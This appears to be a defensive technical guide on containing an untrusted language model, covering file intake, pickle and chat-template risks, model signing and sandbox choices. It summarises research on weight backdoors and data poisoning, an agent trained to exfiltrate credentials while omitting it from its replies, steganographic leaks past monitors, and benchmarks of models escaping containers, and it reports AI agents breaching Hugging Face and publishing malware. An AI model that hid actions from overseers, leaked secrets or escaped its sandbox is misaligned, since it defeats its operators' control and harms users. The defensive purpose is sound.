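# Containing a suspect AI model: isolated fine-tuning and audited inference

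## What a suspect model is and what containment can prevent

A suspect model is an AI model whose weights, files or behaviour its operator has reason not to trust, without proof that it is compromised. Containment is the set of measures that let the operator tune, run and examine such a model while limiting the damage it could do. These measures include an isolated machine, a restricted network, a record of the model's inputs and outputs, and a reliable way to stop it. Much of this comes from ordinary software security, which has long dealt with untrusted programs. The rest is specific to language models, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its file the way a programmer reads source code.

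### Basic terms

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (usually billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one moment. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can change all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Inference is using a trained model to produce output. Both input and output consist of tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word.

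A backdoor is behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Triggers can look ordinary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists rare tokens and fixed phrases, but also a date, a pairing of two or three common technical terms, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so a model that behaves well in tests may still have a backdoor.

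A container runs a program with access only to its own files and the devices its operator assigns to it. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore calls for the host system to guard against "escape" from a container, particularly into other containers on the same host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Either can serve as the isolation boundary, which separates the model's job from the host machine and from other jobs. Egress is any traffic that leaves the isolated environment, such as a file upload or the lookup of an internet address.

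### The running example

A company wants a model to answer its customers' support requests. It downloads one with 32 billion weights from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the download is 64 GB. The model's provenance is incomplete because its page names a well-known base model but doesn't describe the data the uploader used to fine-tune it.

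The model's hidden size is 5,120, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers as the token passes through the layers. This figure largely determines the size of an adapter. A square weight matrix W of 5,120 by 5,120 holds about 26.2 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 163,840 numbers, about 0.6% as many as W.

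The company trains its adapter on 20,000 old support tickets of about 2 KB each, or 40 MB in all. It then serves 50,000 requests a day at about 1,500 tokens each, for a total of 75 million tokens. At first the model only writes text, but the company would later like it to look up orders and issue small refunds.

Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, copying the weights out of the network would take about 85 minutes. Copying out the tickets, which contain customers' names and complaints, would take a little over three seconds. An alarm on unusual traffic volume therefore has a fair chance of catching a transfer of the weights but very little chance of catching a transfer of the tickets.

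### Grounds for suspicion

The company's own doubt is about a file of uncertain origin. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, and they consider manual review impractical at that scale. They describe how an attacker may copy a good model, add harmful code and publish the result as an improved version, or may hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or may tamper with the file in transit or in a cache. A long record and a high download count give some protection against an unknown uploader but none against a hijacked account, because they are the signs that lead people to trust that account.

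Repackaging means that someone other than the developer also handles the model. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and community members convert them into the smaller files that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common single-file format, across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories.

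The publisher may also be the attacker. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examined the case in which the publisher controls the training data and the user chooses a model by benchmark score. Backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original across 18 benchmarks. Backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model scored about six points below the original, but a user could not infer a backdoor from the lower scores, because harmless tuning can also reduce them, as it did on one tool-use test of the larger model.

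Poisoned training data is a separate risk because it can affect a model even when the publisher is honest and nobody has altered the file. Vassilev, in slides on NIST's website, writes that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures and that fine-tuning may also be susceptible. But a percentage is a poor guide for a small tuning set, since 0.001% of 20,000 tickets is a fifth of one ticket.

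The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their proportion of the training data. Matsuoka summarises experiments by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 generally were not. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a more elaborate one by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and adding clean data did not weaken the effect.

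For the company, 750 examples would be just under 4% of its tickets. A hostile customer could not easily supply them by writing in often, because the poison in that experiment was in the assistant's half of the conversation, which support staff write. Someone with write access to the ticket archive could insert them. The threshold may be different for a 32-billion-parameter model or a simpler backdoor, so the company should not treat 750 as a safe limit.

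A developer can also have reason to distrust its own model, even with a complete record of its training, because the model has acted outside its instructions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Checks on origin and file integrity do not help in such cases because nobody has tampered with the model. Matsuoka concludes from several such incidents that a written statement of what a model may access does not enforce a limit on the network.

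Some of these grounds have more evidence than others. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released checkpoint up to 5 August 2026. Hostile code in model files is well established, however. The same analysis cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. This may be partly because hostile code is easier to detect. Scanners can recognise familiar kinds, while investigators have much less to look for when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

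### Routes to harm and the layers that answer them

Whatever the reason for suspecting a model, any harm must reach the operator through code that runs when someone loads the file, text or program code in the outputs, or actions the model takes with tools. Each layer of control covers only some of these routes.

| Route to harm | File checks | Isolation boundary | Network limits | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
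| Code that runs on loading | Stop it if they recognise the code or reject formats that carry code | Confines it to the job's own environment | Block most ways of sending data out | Shows it afterwards, if the code cannot reach the log |
| Harmful text or code in outputs | Can find altered files around the weights, rarely a backdoor in them | No effect | No effect on what the user reads | Helps to find and correct bad answers later |
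| Actions through tools | As for outputs | Limits what a tool can damage | Block unlisted destinations, not misuse of a permitted one | Shows what the model did; stops nothing without a monitor |

**Code that runs on loading.** Some model files contain code as well as data. A file in Python's pickle format can run arbitrary code while the computer unpacks it. Other models come with custom Python modules because the standard libraries don't support their design. Siddiq and colleagues note that once a user agrees to load these modules, they run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. The modules could read the tickets and any stored passwords before the model produces any output.

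This is a new form of an old problem, and the conventional defences work reasonably well. The company can refuse files that carry code, though this rules out some models; Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code. It can load everything else behind an isolation boundary without network access. Logging is the weak layer, because code with full privileges can alter a log on the same machine. The log therefore belongs in the control plane (the systems that start, configure, record and stop a job), which the job must not be able to change.

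Once the risk from loading code is removed, the weights can do little on their own. Matsuoka points out that a locally hosted checkpoint without a network connection cannot contact anyone, even if its weights encode a malicious policy.

**Outputs.** The same sealed checkpoint can still give a wrong answer. Fogel and colleagues showed this by changing the chat template and leaving the weights unaltered. The template is a small program that comes with a model and runs at every request to arrange the conversation into the format the model expects. When an input contained a chosen trigger, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, but they measured no loss on ordinary inputs. The result held across eighteen models from seven families, and the automated security scans on Hugging Face missed the altered files.

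Isolation does not stop a model from giving false answers. Suppose a customer-support model runs in a virtual machine with no network access and writes that a customer's warranty has expired when it has not. The customer believes it and drops the claim. Every barrier has worked as designed, because the company built the system to let only the model's answers out.

Human readers are a weak defence. Customers usually have nothing to compare an answer with, and experts can be misled too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. File checks can catch a changed template if the company has a trustworthy copy to compare it with. For a backdoor in the weights, the company depends on tests before release and on the log afterwards.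 The log at least lets the company find the other customers who received the same wrong answer.

Outputs can also carry secrets. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which tuned models hid 32 bits of information, or four characters, in normal-looking text, and a receiver who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. At that rate, leaking the 40 MB of tickets would take ten million replies, or 200 days of the company's entire traffic, while leaking a 16-character password would take four replies. The channel is therefore a much greater risk to credentials than to bulk data, which is a good argument for keeping credentials out of the model's reach.

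**Tools.** A tool is a program that a model can request, for instance to run a command or query a database. The model only writes the request. The surrounding software, called the agent framework, reads it and carries it out. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) stresses that a correctly formatted request is not yet an action, because the framework can reject it or require authorisation. Operators choose how much to use these controls. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy for coding agents. At level 3, the agent starts to execute actions as well as propose them, but a person still approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result, and by then a mistake may already have reached shared systems.

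Pallakonda and colleagues showed that someone who read only the prompts and replies would not have noticed their agent stealing credentials. When the trigger was present, the agent did the work the user had asked for and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address, on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main test, none of its replies mentioned the transfer. The original model, given the same tool call and its result, mentioned the transfer in over 90% of its replies, so the training caused the omission.

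They then tested a monitor, meaning a rule, classifier or second model that reads activity and either blocks it or raises an alarm. This one checked each tool call before it ran. It caught every malicious call and had a false-positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) of 1.73%. However, all the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the experiment does not show how well the monitor would detect a different one.

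Stopping a leak does not necessarily require spotting it. Matsuoka writes the conditions for one as a conjunction:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

S means that the model has access to a secret, T that the trigger occurs, A that the model has the authority to propose or execute an action, E that a permitted egress path exists, and R that an adversary can receive and decode the result. If any of these is false, the leak fails. The company cannot rule out T without knowing the trigger, and R depends on the adversary. The company controls S, A and E, and can set them without understanding the weights.

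In E's case, an allow-list, which names the destinations a job may contact and blocks everything else, would have stopped a transfer to an unknown address. It would not stop a bad refund, because that request goes to the company's own payment system over an approved connection. The refund tool itself has to enforce a limit, such as a maximum amount or a person's approval for anything above it. This is also a reason to start with text only and add the tools later.

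### The order of work

Before anyone loads the model, the company checks its files and holds them in quarantine, the isolated place where a model stays until it is allowed to interact with real data or users. The company chooses the isolation boundary, then restricts the network, shared services and credentials that the job can reach. It adds the tickets and begins tuning only after these steps are complete.

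Tuning produces a model that nobody has examined yet, so the company does a new inspection and applies a release gate, a stated set of checks that the model must pass before it gets more access. Once the model serves customers, an inference log records their requests, the model's outputs and tool use, and the configuration it ran under. Reviewers and monitors work from this log. The company should also test the containment as a whole and rehearse stopping a run before the first customer uses the model.

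## Receiving the model: file checks and quarantine

Intake is the work between choosing a model on a hub and loading it for the first time. The company removes or rejects anything that could run as a program. It should finish with a read-only copy of the files in quarantine and a written record of where they came from. Intake reveals little about a backdoor in the weights, which the company can look for only by testing the model's behaviour and weights after tuning.

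### Malicious models on public hubs

In the main cases security researchers reported in 2026, the danger came from files and code packed with the weights. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, which it described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials.

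The fake got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. It also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models, or about one repository in 650,000. Five is a minimum, because a scan finds only the kinds of tampering it looks for. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, though fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a model several times. In the largest campaign, the uploader hid a remote-access program for Windows in two model files and altered their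 chat templates after publication.

JFrog reported another case on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published a fake Llama model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it with custom code allowed. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Hugging Face had given no warning about one of the later uploads, which contained no weights.

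A few days later, attackers used the hub mainly to advertise. JFrog counted at least 3,501 hosted demo pages and 201 model repositories, some of them empty, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers' GitHub accounts had also given one another about 340,000 stars.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. Many of these are vulnerable rather than malicious, for example because they use a file format that can carry code. Developers used 3,757 of the flagged models in public source code. Nguyen and colleagues found no check of a model's origin in any of the recurring patterns of use they extracted.

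### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include calls to Python functions. An ordinary model file uses these calls to create the arrays that hold the weights. A malicious file can call a function that runs system commands, and the commands will run while the file is loading.

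A safetensors file begins with an index that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix). The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no way to call a function, but a flaw in the loader could still cause trouble.

GGUF also stores weights as data, but its loaders ignore anything after the last tensor. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader refuses a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly, so nobody can append a program. Checking the file size would not have revealed a one-megabyte program appended to the company's 64 GB model, because it would have added less than 0.002%.

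PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, now restricts what pickle files can do. ThreatRoundup notes that the default setting in version 2.6 and later blocks the pickle files in JFrog's case. This is a useful second defence. Scanning is a weaker defence. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which hostile pickle files evaded current detection tools.

### The intake procedure

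1. **Download to a disposable machine.** The company uses a virtual machine that it will delete afterwards, with no passwords, access keys or customer data on it. (How strong its isolation must be depends on the choice of boundary.) It downloads one fixed revision, since the uploader can change the files at any time. When the download finishes, it disconnects the network. Leaving the hub reachable would be a mistake, because the program in JFrog's case sent stolen data to Hugging Face itself.

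2. **Hash every file.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. SHA-256 is the usual method. At 500 MB a second, hashing 64 GB takes about two minutes. The company does this before opening anything, and includes the small text files.

3. **Compare the hashes.** The company checks them against the publisher's list or signature, preferably from somewhere other than the download page. It should also verify the checking tool, as NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends, because a fake copy of that tool could approve anything.

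4. **Scan.** An ordinary malware scanner looks for known hostile programs, and a model scanner looks for unsafe instructions and data outside the tensors. A warning is strong evidence, but a clean result is weak. Running a suspicious file to see what happens is also unreliable: the program that HiddenLayer analysed looked for signs that it was in a virtual machine.

5. **Convert to a data-only format.** If the weights came as pickle files, the company converts them to safetensors. Conversion requires loading the pickle, so it takes place on the disposable machine, offline and with PyTorch's restrictions on. The company then confirms that every number is the same as before and hashes the new files. A backdoor in the weights survives all this unchanged.

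6. **Store the result read-only.** The converted files go into quarantine storage that later jobs can read but not alter. The list of hashes goes into the control plane. The company deletes the disposable machine, and from then on every job loads this copy and never fetches the model from the hub.

### What a hash or signature proves

A matching hash from the download page proves that the file arrived intact, but it offers little protection against a hijacked account, because whoever can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. The hub itself could also be compromised. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the attacker had stolen cloud and other internal credentials, though the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. A hash from the developer's website, or from a copy that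 another team downloaded months earlier, would be harder for the same attacker to change.

A signature ties the files to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key. The recipient computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate. One signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, so replacing any of them makes the check fail. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025.

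A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed exactly these files. The recipient has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a hostile model with their own key. An attacker who stole the publisher's key could also produce valid signatures.

A model that passes the signature check can still have a backdoor, because a developer can sign it without knowing that it was trained on poisoned data. NVIDIA therefore claims too much when its diagram of the process labels such a model as trusted. A signature also stops others from altering a producer's claims about a model, but does not make those claims true. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is more careful than NVIDIA and describes signed statements about a model's performance as claims by its producer.

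Compressed models leave a further gap. Many people run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the company's model would shrink from 64 GB to about 16 GB. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a developer's signature covers the full-precision weights, not the quantised files that others make from them. They write a quantised file as

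Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here T is the conversion and W the full-precision weights. θ is the compression recipe, C the calibration data that guides it, and M the tokenizer, template and other metadata. E is the environment in which the conversion ran, including the compiler and type of processor. A signature on W does not guarantee what is in the converted file Q, and a dishonest converter can put a backdoor into Q and still give it a valid signature.

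An outsider could check Q by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. However, none of the 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded the environment used for conversion. For four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the files in one common 4-bit format from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight quantised files came out identical on ordinary x86 processors. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem, except where W itself is malicious, since an honest conversion would then reproduce a bad model.

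A company that needs a smaller model can avoid the question by downloading the signed full-precision weights and quantising them itself. The company in the example runs its model at 16 bits and has a different problem, because an unknown person has tuned the base model. A signature from the base model's developer would not cover that person's version. CoSAI proposes chains of signatures that link a model to those it derives from, which would help here only if the uploader took part.

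### The files around the weights

A model repository usually contains several other files that affect what the model does, and the serving software reads them all.

| Item | Why it matters | Check at intake |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Determines which tokens the model receives for a given text | Compare its hash with the base developer's; ask for a reason if it differs |
| Chat template | Can add instructions that the user never sees | Compare it line by line with the developer's |
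| Configuration | Can direct the loader to custom Python files | Compare it with the developer's and remove references to code |
| Custom model code | Runs with the privileges of the program that loads it | Do without it, or have a programmer read all of it |
| Adapters | Change the model's behaviour and come in the same formats as weights | Apply all the steps for weights |
| Serving software | Handles every other file | Install a fixed, patched version from its maintainers |

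The chat template needs particular attention because Hugging Face's scanners missed the altered templates in a February 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues. They recommend extracting the template from the download and comparing it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository. Their alterations took fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so they are easy to miss when reading the file but obvious in a line-by-line comparison. Comparing the prompts that the two templates produce for a few test conversations is not enough, because an altered template can behave normally until its trigger appears.

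Fogel and colleagues doubt that this comparison would work at large scale, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. A company admitting one model would have few alarms to review. It can use the base developer's template unless the uploader trained the model on a different layout, in which case someone has to read and explain every changed line. Running templates in a restricted environment is still worthwhile because it stops them from running commands on the server, but it does not stop them from adding text to the prompt.

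Deleting custom code is safer than relying on a setting that is supposed to block it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, has such a setting, but the security company Zafran found several ways a repository could run code despite it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* attributes them all to a check that ran separately from the loading step. One flaw affected files already on the local disk, so downloading the model before loading it would not have helped.

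Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026. The maintainers advised users who could not update to load only from trusted, audited sources, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). The company would not use Diffusers for a text model, but Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models.

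### The intake record

The record lets someone who was not involved see what the company received and what it changed. For the customer-support model, it might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Public hub; individual uploader, identity unknown |
| Version | One fixed revision, with its identifier, the download date and the name of the employee responsible |
| Weights | 14 pickle files, 64 GB in total; 32 billion weights at 16 bits |
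| Other files | Tokenizer, configuration, chat template and one Python module; no adapters |
| Hashes | SHA-256 for all 18 files; all match the hub's list; no second source available |
| Signature | None |
| Base model | Uploader names a well-known model; number and shapes of tensors match the developer's release |
| Training data | No description |
| Scans | No warnings from the hub's scanners or the company's own |
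| Tokenizer | Identical to the developer's |
| Configuration | One line differs and points to the Python module; line removed |
| Chat template | Four lines differ, all in the layout of tool requests; company uses the developer's version |
| Custom code | Copy of the developer's early model code; standard library now supports the design; module deleted |
| Conversion | Safetensors, offline; all values identical to the originals; new hashes attached |
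| Storage | Read-only quarantine; hash list in the control plane |
| Unresolved | Who tuned the model, and on what data; possible backdoor in the weights |
| Decision | Admit to quarantine only; no tickets and no customers |

The gaps in this record are typical. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some uploaders may describe their data elsewhere on the page. Even so, rejecting every model without dataset metadata would rule out about 93% of the hub. It makes more sense to list the gap as unresolved and give the model less access until later tests are complete.

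### When to reject a model

The company should reject a model when the files contradict the uploader's account of them, or when using it would require running code that nobody can review. Clear grounds include:

- a hash or signature that still fails after a second download, which rules out a damaged transfer;
- instructions to run a script or turn off a security setting;
- a template that looks for particular words from the user and then adds instructions of its own;
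- missing weights, or tensors that do not fit the base model the uploader names;
- data in a weight file that belongs to no tensor;
- an account that imitates a known developer.

High download counts should not offset any of these, given how cheaply the attackers in 2026 obtained them.

At intake, rejecting a bad file is better than repairing it, because the company can still choose another model. Düzgün describes an open-source tool that removes hidden data and altered templates from a GGUF file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and a person who planted a program in the file may also have changed the weights. The tool could help someone who has to recover a model already in use.

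### Late signs of a careless intake

Poor intake may cause no visible trouble for months. One sign is that a model's answers change after a restart even though nobody at the company has updated it, which can happen if the server fetches the latest files from the hub each time it starts. Another is a file on the server whose hash is not in the record. Unfamiliar network connections while a model loads are more urgent signs, as are attempts to use that machine's credentials from elsewhere.

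Sometimes a company sees a public warning about a model and then discovers that nobody knows where the company uses it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a small sentiment-analysis model with over 655,000 downloads that scanners had flagged for unsafe pickle loading. They found 594 references to it in 449 code repositories, and 24 models that others had fine-tuned from it. Five repositories shipped it inside ready-made container images. Replacing the original file would leave those copies in place.

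The damage malicious model files can do depends heavily on where someone first opens them. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter on a Windows computer to treat the machine as fully compromised, reinstall Windows and replace every credential stored there. A company that had opened the same files on a disposable virtual machine, without credentials or a network connection, would only need to delete that machine and find another model.

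## Choosing the isolation boundary

After intake, the company needs somewhere to run the quarantined model. Isolation boundaries differ mainly in how much a job shares with its host, the machine it runs on. If a shared part has a flaw, the job may exploit it to reach everything else that depends on that part.

Only running code can attack a boundary. That code could be a hidden program that the intake checks missed, code that enters through a flaw in the serving software, or commands that the model writes and an agent framework runs. A job that lets the model run its own commands therefore needs a stronger boundary than one that only returns text.

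### From containers to offline clusters

| Boundary | What the job still shares | What a flaw there would expose | Work on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and GPU driver | The host and every other job on it | Yes |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The same, but through far fewer kernel functions | The same, though an attacker usually needs a flaw in gVisor too | Yes, with supported drivers |
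| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | The hypervisor and the hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | Not with Firecracker; possible with Kata |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, which imitates more devices, and the hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | Yes, with whole cards |
| Dedicated host | Network, storage and management systems | Those systems, and later jobs on the same machine | Yes |
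| Offline cluster | Other machines in the cluster, and the disks that staff carry in and out | The rest of the cluster | Yes, across many machines |

A container is an ordinary process that the kernel restricts in several ways. Namespaces control which files, processes and network connections are visible to it. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time it can use. A seccomp filter blocks some system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data. A container doesn't need to start a second operating system, so it is usually ready in under a second and runs at almost full speed. The operator has to keep the kernel and the container software patched and get the settings right, because one setting that is too permissive can defeat the isolation entirely.

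gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the job and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that runs outside the host's own kernel, in what programmers call user space. It answers most system calls itself and passes only a small selection to the host. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found system calls 2.2 times slower under gVisor and file opening 216 times slower. Google has since reworked the file handling, so current versions should do better. These costs also matter less for a language model than for a database, since most of the work happens on the GPU. The company's model arrived as 14 weight files, and opening 14 files is quick even at the 2019 speed.

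Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, runs each job in a small virtual machine, or microVM. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a microVM starts running its application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. Kata Containers also runs containers inside small virtual machines, and operators can keep using their normal container tools. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a job that exploits a kernel flaw gains control of only that machine. To get further, the job would have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The operator has to patch the kernels inside the virtual machines as well as the host's.

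A full virtual machine emulates more hardware than a microVM and typically takes from several seconds to a minute to start. Emulating more hardware requires more code that could contain a flaw, so a full virtual machine is not necessarily the stronger boundary. Its main advantage for AI work is that it can take control of whole GPUs. It also needs more upkeep because it contains a complete operating system.

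A dedicated host runs a single job at a time, so there are no other jobs on the machine to attack. The main drawback is idle hardware. If a job needs two GPUs and the company reserves a machine with eight, six go unused. Preparing the machine means reinstalling it, which takes minutes to hours. A job that runs directly on the hardware might also alter the firmware, the software built into the machine's components, and reinstalling the machine does not undo that. Running the job in a virtual machine on the dedicated host reduces this risk.

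An offline cluster has no connection to any other network. Staff have to bring in models, data and software updates on disks and check everything they take out. Updates tend to arrive late, so known flaws stay unpatched longer than on a connected cluster. An offline cluster suits a developer that studies dangerous models for months, but it cannot handle customer requests.

### How well models escape from containers

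Large providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well AI models can break out of such containers. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, released their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026.

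It has 18 scenarios. In each, the researchers put a container with one publicly known weakness inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine and could not reach the researchers' own computers. They gave the model a command line in the container and told it to escape, but did not tell it which weakness was present. To succeed, the model had to submit a secret string stored in a file on the virtual machine. Each model had five trials per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per trial.

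Four scenarios involved orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight involved the container's settings or the runtime that starts it, and six involved the kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other experts gave broadly similar ratings. The table shows the results for the two best models in the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

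| Difficulty | Scenarios | Class of weakness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Excessive permissions, or access to the host's files, processes or management tools | High for both |
| 3 | 7 | Excessive permissions (2), known runtime flaws (2), known kernel flaws (3) | 40% for each |
| 4–5 | 5 | Known orchestration flaws (3), known kernel flaws (2) | None |

Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its trials, which implies that it succeeded in nearly every trial at the two easiest levels. (Marchand and colleagues give its overall rate as 56% elsewhere.) All six scenarios at those levels were configuration mistakes of the kind people make when they set up a test environment in a hurry. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Success rates rose steadily as models used more tokens, so a model that fails on a small token budget may succeed on a larger one.

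Later models escaped much more often. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. It failed in 14 of its 90 trials, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 31 of 90. The newer models had 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times as many as the first group, so the larger budget accounts for part of the improvement. Even so, operators can no longer safely leave a flaw unpatched on the assumption that it is too difficult for a model to exploit.

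The researchers put a weakness in every container and did not monitor the attempts or penalize noisy ones, so these figures don't measure the odds of escape from a well-maintained container. Correct settings would have removed eight of the 18 weaknesses, and the other ten were software flaws that already had fixes. But a newly discovered kernel flaw can make even a carefully configured container vulnerable until a patch is available.

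A low score does not always mean that a model lacks the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of trials, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens. In many of its messages, it asked for authorisation before it would continue. An operator should not treat this reluctance as part of the boundary, especially if someone else may have tuned the model to behave differently.

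The benchmark uncovered some practical problems with using a virtual machine, although it did not test escape from one. During development, models found four routes that the researchers had not intended. Two worked because the virtual machine still accepted its default login credentials. In the longer runs, some models crashed the virtual machine. The virtual machine should therefore have its own credentials and contain nothing that other jobs need.

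Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it. This advice is sensible for a suspect model because hostile code from its files would have much the same access as the models in these tests. The code itself could be less sophisticated if an attacker could send it instructions.

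### GPUs

A job in an ordinary container uses the host's GPU driver, which is large and runs partly in the kernel. A flaw in the driver can therefore expose the host even if the container is well configured. gVisor passes a limited set of GPU requests to the same driver, so it protects the host less well from GPU requests than from other requests.

Containers also need extra software to reach a GPU. For NVIDIA cards this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges on the host when it sets up each container. The security company Wiz disclosed critical flaws in the toolkit in September 2024 and July 2025. In both cases, an attacker could have used a hostile container image to take control of the whole machine. NVIDIA fixed the flaws, but an operator who chooses containers has to treat the toolkit as part of the boundary and update it promptly.

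Passthrough avoids much of this exposure by giving a virtual machine direct control of a whole card. A hardware unit called an IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's memory the card can access, so the job cannot use the card to read the host's memory. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so a flaw in it exposes only that machine. The virtual machine and the host still share the card's firmware, and whoever uses the card next inherits any state the job leaves on it.

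Some operators divide one card among several jobs to save money. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, splits certain cards into as many as seven slices with separate memory and processing units. Time-slicing is a simpler method in which jobs take turns on the whole card. It does not reserve memory for each job, so one job can use up the memory or cause a failure that affects the others. MIG is the better choice for tenants who do not trust each other, although they still share one physical card and its firmware.

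Neither suits the company's model. The weights need 64 GB, and the largest partial slice of an 80 GB card has 40 GB. Splitting the model across slices of several cards would also work poorly, because MIG slices generally cannot exchange data directly with other GPUs. The company therefore needs whole cards. It uses two for each job, because one would leave only 16 GB for the working data of a training run or of conversations in progress.

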